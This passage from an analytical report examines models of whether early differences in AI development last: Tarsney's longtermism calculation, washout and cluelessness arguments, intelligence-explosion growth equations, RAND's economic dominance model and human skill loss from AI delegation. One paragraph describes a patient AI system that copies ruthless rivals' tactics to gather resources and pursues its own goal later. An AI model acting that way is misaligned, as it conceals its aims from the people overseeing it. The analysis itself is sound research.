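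| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Rise in the chance that S holds in 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| t | Years counted from that date | |
| T | When the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| vₑ | Yearly value of S on Earth | 600,000 units |
| vₛ | Yearly value of S per settled star | 30,000 units |
| t₀ | When settlement of other stars begins | 0 |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
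| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | |
| r | Nullifying events per year | Left open |

For distances x up to 130,000 light years, which covers the Milky Way, n(x) is (4/3)πx³d₁, where d₁ = 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year. Beyond that, n(x) is (4/3)π[x³d₂ + 130,000³(d₁ − d₂)], where d₂ = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the much lower density of stars in the surrounding group of galaxies. If x is zero or negative, n(x) is zero. The value of p comes from assuming that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work.

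The part in square brackets is the value at stake each year. It grows with the cube of time, because settlers fill an expanding sphere. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that no nullifying event has happened yet. However small r is, this factor eventually shrinks faster than the cube grows.

The research is worth more than the health programmes if r, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Around that threshold, the research's value is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so cutting r from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises the value from 3.3 units to about 33,000. Nearly all of that value comes within the first one or two million years.

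If people never leave the Solar System, the star term drops out and the formula becomes EV = p × vₑ × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt, with T cut to 500 million years. In this steady-state version, the research comes out ahead only if r is below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. But Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic inputs, and nobody can measure p or how much value the Solar System will hold. If p is one in ten billion and the Solar System holds a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold rises by a factor of 500,000 to 0.006, or about one event every 170 years.

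Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. If we assign interstellar settlement a probability of only one in a thousand and, given settlement, assign the same probability to r being one in a million or lower, the research is still worth at least 47 units. But nearly all of that value depends on both conditions holding, which has a one-in-a-million probability, and on the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney concludes that the long-term option does well for someone who maximises expected value and accepts bets on tiny probabilities, but that for anyone who distrusts such bets, its merit depends on how favourable the real odds are.

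Tarsney's main example is extinction, which is unusually hard to undo. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values, because later generations can more easily reverse them or might make the same reforms anyway. Most of the early differences people discuss for AI are reforms of this kind, so in the model their effects would probably fade sooner than those of extinction, unless AI makes them harder to reverse.

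### Whether reversals become rarer

Tarsney keeps r constant partly to set a harder test for longtermism. Many people think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which risks will fall. Tarsney calls this plausible but speculative. He points out that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that now worry people most, so later technology may bring new ones.

Those who expect lock-in and those who expect early differences to wash out disagree largely about this assumption. The table follows an early difference that has a 10 percent chance of reversal in the first period.

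| Chance of reversal after that | Survives 50 periods | Survives a million periods | Survives forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 10 percent | 0.5 percent | Practically never | Never |
| 10 percent divided by the number of the period | 63 percent | 24 percent | Never |
| Halves every period | 81 percent | 81 percent | 81 percent |

As long as each period's chance of reversal is below 100 percent, a difference can last forever only if those chances, added up over unlimited time, come to a finite total. Reversals can become rarer without meeting this condition, as in the middle row, although a 24 percent chance of lasting a million periods would satisfy most planners. A difference also can't last forever if the chance of reversal never falls below some small minimum. If the chance halves each period but never drops below 0.01 percent, the difference will eventually disappear, though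 it will probably last for thousands of periods first.

Escape velocity, described earlier, is an example of the bottom row. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he isn't very confident the mechanisms that could make reversals this rare will arise. Nobody has measured how the rate of reversals changes over time under any of these mechanisms.

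Uncertainty about the rate of reversal also strengthens the case for persistence. Suppose the chance of reversal per period is equally likely to be a constant 10 percent or a constant 0.1 percent. The difference then has about a 48 percent chance of surviving 50 periods, whereas using the average of the two rates would give 7.5 percent. Differences that have already lasted a long time probably have the low rate, which is why, as Tarsney notes, uncertainty about the rate makes the effective rate fall over time even if the true rate never does.

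### A billion years

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that effects more than a billion years away should have no influence on decisions. One of his arguments is that the risk of washout compounds over time. If an action's good effects have a 50 percent chance of washing out each century, the chance that they last a billion years is one in 2 to the power of ten million. He then uses more optimistic numbers, with a 1 percent chance that humanity nearly eliminates extinction risk and locks in good values within 10,000 years, followed by a 1 percent risk of washout every million years. Even if the lock-in happens, its effects have only a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

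The arithmetic is correct, but the rate is an assumption. If the rate were 1 percent per billion years instead of per million, the same lock-in would have a 99 percent chance of lasting a billion years. In the cubic equation, halving the random pushes made switches hundreds of times rarer, so a thousandfold change in the rate doesn't require an extreme change in the world. Schwitzgebel's better reason for expecting washout is that a rigid system might fail to respond to new dangers, and that creative future people are unlikely to stay bound to today's values. Proponents of the lock-in argument dispute both predictions.

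He also argues that if the universe lasts forever, raising a hand will eventually have infinitely many good and bad effects. Even a 0.1 percent chance of such a universe makes expected values undefined. The argument applies to a bistable world as much as to any other, but it has no bearing on how long a particular difference lasts. It also makes it impossible to compare donating to charity with burning down a neighbour's house, so it mainly shows that calculations over unlimited time need a different method.

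Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone can tell good effects from bad ones so far ahead. He imagines a nuclear war with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If people survive, the war scares them into cutting the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1.9 percent per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 14.0 percent with the war and 13.3 percent without it. He uses the example to show how easily a story with numbers can support almost anything, and it is even more fragile than he says. If the survivors cut the risk only to 1.95 percent, the war's advantage disappears. Bistability doesn't solve this problem, because knowing that a choice will last doesn't tell anyone which choice is better.

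Schwitzgebel is much less sceptical about a timescale of a thousand years. He thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over that period, and he supports work on the risks of AI for the same reason.

### Not knowing which way to push

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes harmless ignorance about the future from a more serious kind. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive. These effects don't shrink over time or cancel out. If each effect is a random step forward or backward, the average distance from zero after 10,000 steps is about 80 steps.

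Still, for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves concludes that the two stories deserve equal probability, so they cancel out when we compare helping with not helping. Lenman had objected that giving equal probability to equally supported possibilities leads to contradictions. If we don't know the colour of a book's cover, the rule gives red a probability of one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller one when each colour is a separate possibility. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule fails, but points out that the statistics of medical trials also rely on some version of it.

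The serious kind of ignorance arises when there are real arguments on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad. Treating these arguments as evenly balanced would be arbitrary. Greaves tentatively suggests that a rational person might hold a set of probability estimates, some favouring one action and some the other, in which case expected value may not settle what to do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of ignorance fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

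Most proposals about AI involve the serious kind of uncertainty. For example, a restriction might slow a rival or spur it on, but the two possibilities aren't symmetric. Evidence about how governments respond to restrictions could help decide between them, whereas no similar evidence is available in the old lady example.

The quality of forecasts also matters. Suppose a planner estimates an action's benefit in each future year, and each estimate equals the true benefit plus an error whose variance, f(t), grows with distance in time. Before seeing any evidence, the planner assumes that each year's true benefit has mean zero and variance σ². If the benefits and errors are both normally distributed, then under Bayes's rule the planner should multiply the estimate for year t by 1/(1 + f(t)/σ²).

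If the ratio f(t)/σ² rises by 0.1 a year, an estimate keeps half its value at 10 years and about a hundredth at 1,000 years. A steady predicted benefit then adds up to about 46 years' worth over a thousand years and only about 115 over a million. If the variance grows faster than linearly, for example as t², the total stays below a fixed limit however long the benefit seems to last.

A bistable system is an exception, because the error stops growing once the system has settled. Anyone who knows which attractor it is near can then predict year 1,000 almost as well as year 10. If the ratio levels off at 9, a tenth of the estimate remains indefinitely, so a million years count as roughly 100,000. But this helps only a planner who can predict the effect of an action before the system settles, and that prediction is hardest near a basin boundary.

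### Convergence through competition

A stronger challenge to the importance of early differences is that the world may have only one attractor. Early differences would then fade even without random shocks, and making AI systems more loyal to their first owners would only slow this down. Competition is one force that could produce a single attractor. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a past example. According to Assadi, nobody chose it, and it happened because of competitive pressures.

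Suppose one group carefully checks that each new generation of its AI systems shares its values, and therefore grows 0.1 percent a year more slowly than a group that doesn't check. If the careful group starts with 99 percent of all resources, the careless group catches up after about 4,600 years. If they start level, the careless group has 99 percent by then. Either way, the careless group eventually has nearly everything, and the careful group's head start only delays this.

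Competition can erase early differences in values only if values affect success and the same values win whoever the competitors are. The second condition could easily fail, because a group that keeps its promises may do well among others that keep theirs and badly among cheats. Competition then has several stable outcomes, and the starting mix of groups determines which one the world reaches. The history of life offers some evidence on how often selection produces the same result.

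The first condition could fail too. A patient AI system with almost any goal can see that it needs resources first, copy the tactics of its most ruthless rival and pursue its own goal later. If every competitor did this, values would no longer affect success and selection between them would stop. But keeping a goal intact puts a system at a disadvantage, because a system that worries about its successors' loyalty has to test them and may hesitate to copy itself widely or adopt a promising new design. The lock-in argument is right that storing the original goal without errors takes few resources, but checking that a redesigned and much more capable successor still follows it may take many.

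A dominant actor could also stop the competition, although its own departments and AI systems might still compete with one another. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many countries or a strong advantage for defence could in principle hold competition back, and finds it difficult to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them.

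Whether early differences survive would then depend on how fast selection works. At 0.1 percent a year, selection would change the ratio between the two groups by only about 5 percent in 50 years, so a world government formed at that point would inherit nearly the original balance. But AI systems might go through many generations in a year. If the careless group gained 10 percent on the careful one every month, it would overcome a 99-to-1 disadvantage in just over four years.

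### Convergence through reflection

People might also come to agree by thinking hard about what is right. This requires that most of them reflect, that reflection leads them to similar views from different starting points, and that they act on their conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a demanding version, in which most people find out what is truly good and are motivated to pursue it. They may have favourite projects, but they would give them up on learning that something else was better.

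In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think this kind of convergence is unlikely. They reject two arguments for it, one based on how much people already agree and one based on past moral progress. Present agreement is weak evidence in any case, because people who share a biology and talk to each other may agree for reasons that wouldn't apply to AI systems or isolated societies.

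But early differences could disappear if everyone converged on the same view, even a mistaken one, because it would then matter just as little who had been ahead in 2026. So the case against convergence on the truth doesn't rule out convergence altogether.

Even if moral views reliably converge, they take time to do so. Suppose that each generation of open debate halves the distance between two moral views. After ten generations, about a thousandth of the original disagreement is left, and the starting points hardly matter. But if a ruler with loyal AI systems ends the debate after two generations, a quarter of the disagreement is left, and the ruler's position on it becomes law.

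## Models of AI growth and of leads between rivals

The careful and careless groups described earlier each grew at a steady rate, but AI may not, because AI systems now do some of the research that leads to better AI systems. If a better system speeds up that research, the next improvement arrives sooner and speeds it up again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965 and expected it to cause an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement, even when people still do most of the work. Feedback strong enough to accelerate growth might also turn a small lead into a large one.

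### The simplest growth equation

Let A be the ability of the best AI systems, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^r

Better AI makes research faster, but each further idea is harder to find. The exponent r combines these two effects. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if r = 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1. When A starts at 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)), or e^t if r = 1.

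| Time | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

A rises forever in the first two cases and becomes infinite at time 10 in the third. The growth rate g, which is the speed of progress divided by A, changes according to dg/dt = (r − 1)g². At r = 1 the right side is zero, so the growth rate stays constant. If r is even slightly lower, the growth rate falls towards zero, and if r is slightly higher, it becomes infinite in finite time. The model is therefore structurally unstable at r = 1.

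The three cases are hard to tell apart from early data. After one time unit they are only about 5 percent apart, and the growth rate has fallen by 9 percent, stayed the same or risen by 11 percent. No existing measure of AI ability is accurate enough to detect differences this small reliably.

A tiny change in r also takes a long time to matter. With r = 1.01, A becomes infinite at time 100, while with r = 1 it never does. But at time 10, A is about 37,600 for r = 1.01, compared with 22,026 for r = 1. If progress runs into some limit before then, the difference in r has little practical effect.

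### Time per cycle

The infinite value is a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up. Many models of AI research contain such a date, though few if any researchers expect a real quantity to become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what produces the asymptote. If we replace A^r with any positive function f(A), the time A takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity, so there is an asymptote only if that integral is finite.

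If f(A) = A log A, A grows much faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. Starting from 2, it reaches about 1.1 million after three time units and a number with over 6,600 digits after ten. The simple model rules out this middle case because it uses a power of A, so growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord's main objection is that improvement comes in cycles. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Suppose each cycle takes one time unit and adds A^r to A. With r = 1.1, A is about 7,900 after ten cycles instead of infinite. A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large each gain is.

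An asymptote requires that the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and that A grow without limit over those cycles. If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote, even if every cycle multiplies A by an enormous and rising factor. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is an asymptote even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A. In an example Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, computers do the research that doubles computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the whole infinite series ends after four years.

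Cycle times probably can't shrink towards zero. Ord points out that improving the software around a model can take seconds, but better training takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The fast cycles cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so the improvements they allow should soon run out. Ord considers it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI takes over research, continue at a fast exponential rate once cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The mathematics is secure, but the minimum cycle time is a judgement. It is a reasonable one because experiments and construction take time.

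Growth without an asymptote could still be very disruptive. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Ord also shows that more accurate data wouldn't fully solve the measurement problem. Whether there is an asymptote depends on f(A) at every future level of A, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether one exists without an assumption about the shape of f. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising in that pattern, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote.

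### Estimates of the feedback

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates whether AI research could speed itself up with a fixed number of researchers and chips. The model begins with an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. AI raises R through its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

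Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The growth rate keeps rising only if both of these ratios are above 1:

- Efficiency returns, λη/β, where a 1 percent rise in A raises efficiency by η percent. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles.
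- Capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), where a 1 percent rise in A shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ percent, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. This is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort.

In the long run, the exponent r equals 1 + β × (the smaller of these two ratios − 1), so r is above 1 exactly when both ratios are.

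Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing efficiency growth, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by growth in research staff, 0.86 a year. The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability returns, 3.45 with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, relies on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Ord warns that this measure could become infinite while AI still lacked important human abilities, so the capability estimate may be too high.

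Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates that correspond to efficiency returns:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli's own, mainly from prices of using open models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another analysis | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Doubling times in several fields | None | 1–4 |

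Most of these ranges include values above and below 1. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli says this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are rough and come from different periods. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be a major bottleneck.

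The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, although the lowest counts only improvements that don't depend on the scale of training. At the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model, but if the true ratio is 2.52, it would take a cut of about 60 percent. A small early policy could therefore matter greatly, but only if the true ratio is near the threshold.

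### When research runs out of room

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. If the boost and the rate of hardening are constant and there is no delay, this gives the simple growth equation, with r equal to 1 plus the boost minus the hardening, so the reproduction number is above 1 exactly when r is.

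But Burtsev's version has a frontier, the highest level that the current approach to AI can reach. Research gets harder without limit as AI approaches the frontier, so the reproduction number falls towards zero and the explosive phase ends. In illustrative runs without feedback, AI reaches the level that represents AGI after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. These times fall to about 13 and 25 years with moderate feedback, and to 4.5 and just under 5 years with strong feedback. In the moderate case, the reproduction number is above 1 for a while but drops below 1 well before AI reaches the AGI level.

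Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different patterns rather than estimating it from data. All the runs approach the same frontier, which is the single attractor in the terms used earlier. Early differences therefore permanently shift the dates at which runs reach a given level, but not the final level. A new approach to AI could raise the frontier and start another explosive phase.

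The speed of progress doesn't show whether the reproduction number is above 1. More money and staff speed up progress without changing the number, and a system that has just crossed the threshold accelerates too slowly for anyone to notice. The delay between rounds of improvement also limits how fast improvements can compound. With a reproduction number of 2 and a half-year cycle, their effects can double at most once every half year, however much a company spends.

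### Two rivals with the same equation

Now suppose that two rivals both follow dA/dt = A^r, and that the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. The leader's level divided by the follower's is then:

| Time | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 2.71 |
| 9.8 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 620 |

With r below 1, the ratio of leader to follower shrinks towards 1, although the absolute gap still grows, from 0.1 to about 50 at time 10. With r = 1, the ratio never changes. With r = 1.1, the ratio grows without bound as time approaches 9.905, when the leader becomes infinite; the follower becomes infinite at time 10. In this last case a level start is a boundary, as in the cubic equation, and whoever starts slightly ahead pulls away.

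In all three cases, however, the follower reaches each level about 0.095 time units after the leader. If AI ability starts out growing 2.7-fold a year, that delay is about 35 days. The exponent affects only how much progress the leader makes in those days. If research moved at ten times its old pace, a rival nine months behind would trail by as much progress as used to take seven and a half years.

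The unbounded ratio also depends on the model having no ceiling. Suppose that r = 1.1 but neither rival can exceed a million times the follower's starting level. When the leader reaches that ceiling, it is only 45 percent ahead, and the follower reaches it about 35 days later. Improvement in discrete cycles has a similar effect. If each rival improves once per time unit, the lead grows from 10 percent to about 18 percent after ten cycles, by which time both rivals have reached infinity in the continuous model.

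The calculation assumes that neither rival learns from the other. Burtsev also models rivals who do, and shows that progress across a network of laboratories can be explosive even when it wouldn't be at any of them alone. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories generates 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. The total is 1.1, so their combined progress accelerates. But the difference between the laboratories has a reproduction number of only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it fades quickly, and explosive progress doesn't produce a runaway winner in this case.

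### RAND's model of economic dominance

A country could also pull ahead by using AI more, even without AI that improves itself. Sytsma (2026) models this possibility for a leading and a following bloc in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour in all production. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, in how widely they use AI and in hardware, and calculates the income gap from these and the blocs' capital.

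When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, the central equations are, in simplified notation,

du/dt = −au + bv

dv/dt = cu − kv

Here u is the gap in quality and v is the gap in use, both in logarithms. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge to the follower, closes the quality gap at rate a, and the gap in use closes at rate k. Wider use generates data and experience that improve quality, with strength b, and better quality encourages wider use, with strength c. If k is above zero, the gaps close when ak is greater than bc and widen when ak is smaller.

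Suppose each gap would halve in five years on its own, so that a and k are both about 0.14 and their product is about 0.02. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the blocs converge. If b and c are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the logarithmic gaps eventually double about every 12 years. Tripling the speed of diffusion would make the blocs converge again. Whether an early lead lasts therefore depends on how fast diffusion is relative to the other feedbacks.

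A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity limits how quickly the leader can expand its use of AI. But the leader has more income than its rivals to spend on hardware, so the shortage can protect its lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying inputs and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in only 20 to 24 percent of them, whatever the length of the head start, because in the model's equations the size of a gap has no effect on whether it grows. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to which bloc is ahead but not to the size of its lead, although a longer head start did make the divergence more severe. When capital adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year one.

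The low share of convergence is weak evidence about the real world, because it depends heavily on the ranges of the inputs. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.5 to 0.3. A negative value means that a lead in quality reinforces itself, so over 60 percent of the runs had built-in feedback that prevents convergence. Even in the other runs, *ak* could not exceed about 0.11, while *bc* averaged 0.25. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold income gap, 96 percent had a negative *a*.

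Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader had five times its income. The results cover only runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap. A strong package of measures against the leader's AI research and hardware kept the gap below that level for the full 20 years in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing quality, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. The model leaves out alliances and many other political responses.

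According to a footnote in Sytsma's report, if catching up gets easier as the gap grows, fewer leads widen, and those that do level off at a large but finite size. The simplest version for a single gap is du/dt = 0.1u − 0.01u³, which is the cubic equation again. The gap settles at about 3.16 in natural logarithms, or 24-fold, instead of growing forever.

### A temporary boom with a lasting result

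In the models so far, a temporary push matters because it changes who is ahead. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, describes how a temporary mistake by investors could permanently change a whole economy.

In this model, AI lets capital do work that people used to do, which shifts income towards the owners of capital. As they get richer, they save more and accept lower returns, so the economy can sustain more capital. This feedback can create two stable states, one with less capital and one with more, and a threshold between them. In Caballero's numerical example, the low state has 1.15 units of capital, the threshold is at 1.28 and the high state has 1.53.

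If investors value capital correctly, the economy never moves from the low state to the high one. But suppose they wrongly expect AI capital to earn an extra 5 percent a year. Share prices rise and firms invest more. As evidence comes in, the extra return they expect falls to 0.05/(1 + ht) after t years, where h is the initial speed of learning. With h = 0.05, it takes 20 years to halve, and capital passes the threshold in time. Share prices later fall, but the economy continues to the high state. With h = 1, the expected extra return halves in one year, the boom ends too early and the economy returns to where it started. An 11 percent rise in capital is enough to reach the threshold, after which capital keeps growing on its own until it is a third above its starting level.

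The model has two stable states only under special conditions. If the owners of capital didn't save more as they got richer, there would normally be only one, and every boom would eventually fade. In the numerical example, raising general productivity by 2 percent or lowering it by 3 percent leaves only one stable state. Caballero chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show that the real economy is near such a threshold. The high state lasts forever only because the model contains no later shocks.

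### Which results survive a different equation

The least robust results in these models are infinite ability and infinite leads. Ability no longer becomes infinite if the model includes a ceiling or a minimum cycle time, and a lead no longer becomes infinite if rivals share a ceiling or can catch up more easily. The lasting effect that Caballero finds disappears under different assumptions about saving.

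The constant delay between rivals is more robust. It holds whenever both rivals follow the same rule and each one's progress depends only on its own level. It fails if they share discoveries, or if one has a lasting advantage such as cheaper electricity or more chips. All the growth models and RAND's also include a threshold between feedback that fades and feedback that grows, although its position depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

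Whether a lead is growing can depend on the scale used to measure it. If r = 1, the leader's A stays 10 percent higher forever, but the ratio between the logarithms of the two levels shrinks towards 1. Ord notes that ratings of chess programs are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in strength. The choice of scale affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it has an asymptote.

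None of these models includes theft of AI systems, war or a government takeover of a company. They also leave out how carefully each rival tests its systems and whether the systems do what their owners want. Most importantly for the long run, the leader in these models cannot use a temporary advantage to stop the follower for good. Where both rivals face the same ceiling, the follower reaches it too, so a small lead decides the long-run outcome only if the leader permanently stops the follower before then.

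## Models of safety races and of human reliance on AI

Early differences could also last even if no rival wins. How people first use AI could determine whether a profession keeps its skills, and the number of careful developers at the start could determine whether careful development survives competition. Researchers have modelled both cases with equations that, like the cubic, can have two attractors.

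### Skill and reliance

A student who hands homework to an AI system may get better marks this week but practises less. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe this trade-off with two equations, where θ is the student's skill, from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the student delegates:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

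Here a is the AI's skill on the same scale, Δ is the strength of forgetting compared with learning, and κ is how quickly habits change.

The skill equation assumes that students learn only from tasks they do themselves, and learn more the further their work is from perfect. Skill fades in proportion to the share of tasks they delegate. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and makes students with almost no skill learn very slowly. The reliance equation compares the errors in the student's own work, (1 − θ)², with those in the AI's, (1 − a)². Students delegate more while the AI does better than they do and less once it does worse, without considering how delegating affects their skill.

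If a teacher fixes p, the share of tasks that students delegate to the AI, the only attractor is a skill of (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, students who delegate a tenth of their tasks end at 0.82, whatever skill they start with. When students choose p themselves, there are two attractors. As a student's skill falls, the AI looks better, so the student delegates more and loses more skill, until they delegate everything and can do nothing alone. If skill rises instead, the AI looks worse, and the student ends up fully skilled and delegates nothing.

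The boundary between the two basins passes through a saddle point, a resting state that attracts the system along one line and repels it in other directions. At the saddle, the student is as skilled as the AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's default case (a = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), it lies at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third. Two students with a skill of 0.5 who start by delegating 33 and 34 percent of their tasks therefore end at opposite extremes. Beginners are more vulnerable because less skilled students cross the boundary at a lower delegated share.

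Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI enlarges the low-skill basin, the set of starting points that lead to low skill. If a, the quality of the AI's work, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a share of 11 percent. A student with a skill of 0.5 can then safely delegate at most 11 percent of tasks, down from 33 percent. At a = 1, where the AI's work is perfect, everyone who delegates at all ends up without skill. So in this model the starting point affects the outcome only while the most skilled people still do better work than AI.

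A student who starts at 0.4 may do better work with the AI at first but would eventually do better without it, so early results give little warning of the later disadvantage. The AI's benefit lasts, at most, until the student would have reached the AI's skill by working alone. That takes about 0.7 time units if a is 0.5 and about 11 if a is 0.9.

The equations imply that, in the default case, a school could remove the low-skill outcome by making students do more than two thirds of their tasks alone. Their skill would then settle above the AI's, and they would choose to stop delegating. Under a weaker rule, both outcomes remain possible, and the starting point still determines which one occurs.

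Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show qualitative patterns and didn't calibrate it to real students. The complete loss of skill depends on students learning nothing from the AI's work. If they learn from it as fast as they forget, their skill in the low state is half the AI's. Two outcomes still appeared when Huang and Vishnoi varied this and several other assumptions, though they checked most of these variants with simulations or partial analysis, not full proofs.

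### A critical level of AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar feedback and add social pressure, so that people delegate more when others do. They measure AI capability as a fraction of expert human performance and claim that human skill collapses once AI passes about 0.85. Their simulations of 100 people gave these results:

| AI capability | Average human skill at the end |
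| --- | --- |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

For any AI capability below 1, the equations have a skilled attractor and a dependent one. The skilled attractor loses its stability only at 1, so the equations contain no threshold at 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random variation that pushes people across the boundary between the two, but people's initial skill and delegation probably matter at least as much. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks, so AI at 0.85 is already slightly better than they are. Without random variation, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 percent of their tasks stay near full skill for every capability below 1. Random variation is also unlikely to be the main cause because the equations without it generally predict larger losses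 than the simulations do.

The tipping point of 0.85 is therefore specific to one starting population. It would be alarming if it applied generally, because GPT-4 reached 0.86 on Park and colleagues' measure in March 2023.

Park and colleagues' main empirical test uses PISA, the OECD's international school tests. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries. But they used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation, so the fit tests only the equation for skill, which has one attractor when delegation is held fixed. It does not test the feedback from skill to delegation, which produces the second attractor.

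They also fitted the rate of forgetting in four fields, including aviation and endoscopy. They chose each field's rate to match a single observed decline, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their decay rates but not bistability or a critical level.

Their claim of irreversibility is weaker than it looks. They say that a society that had completely lost a skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of it, but solving their equation with their own numbers gives about 92, less than half the length of one simulation. The larger figure seems to leave out the fact that people learn faster as their skill returns. The dependent state in this model lasts mainly because people keep using AI, so a long enough ban on AI would end it.

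Compulsory practice helps less than the headline result suggests. At an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises their final skill by 92 percent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Requiring 40 percent of tasks raises it to 0.53.

### When the skilled state disappears

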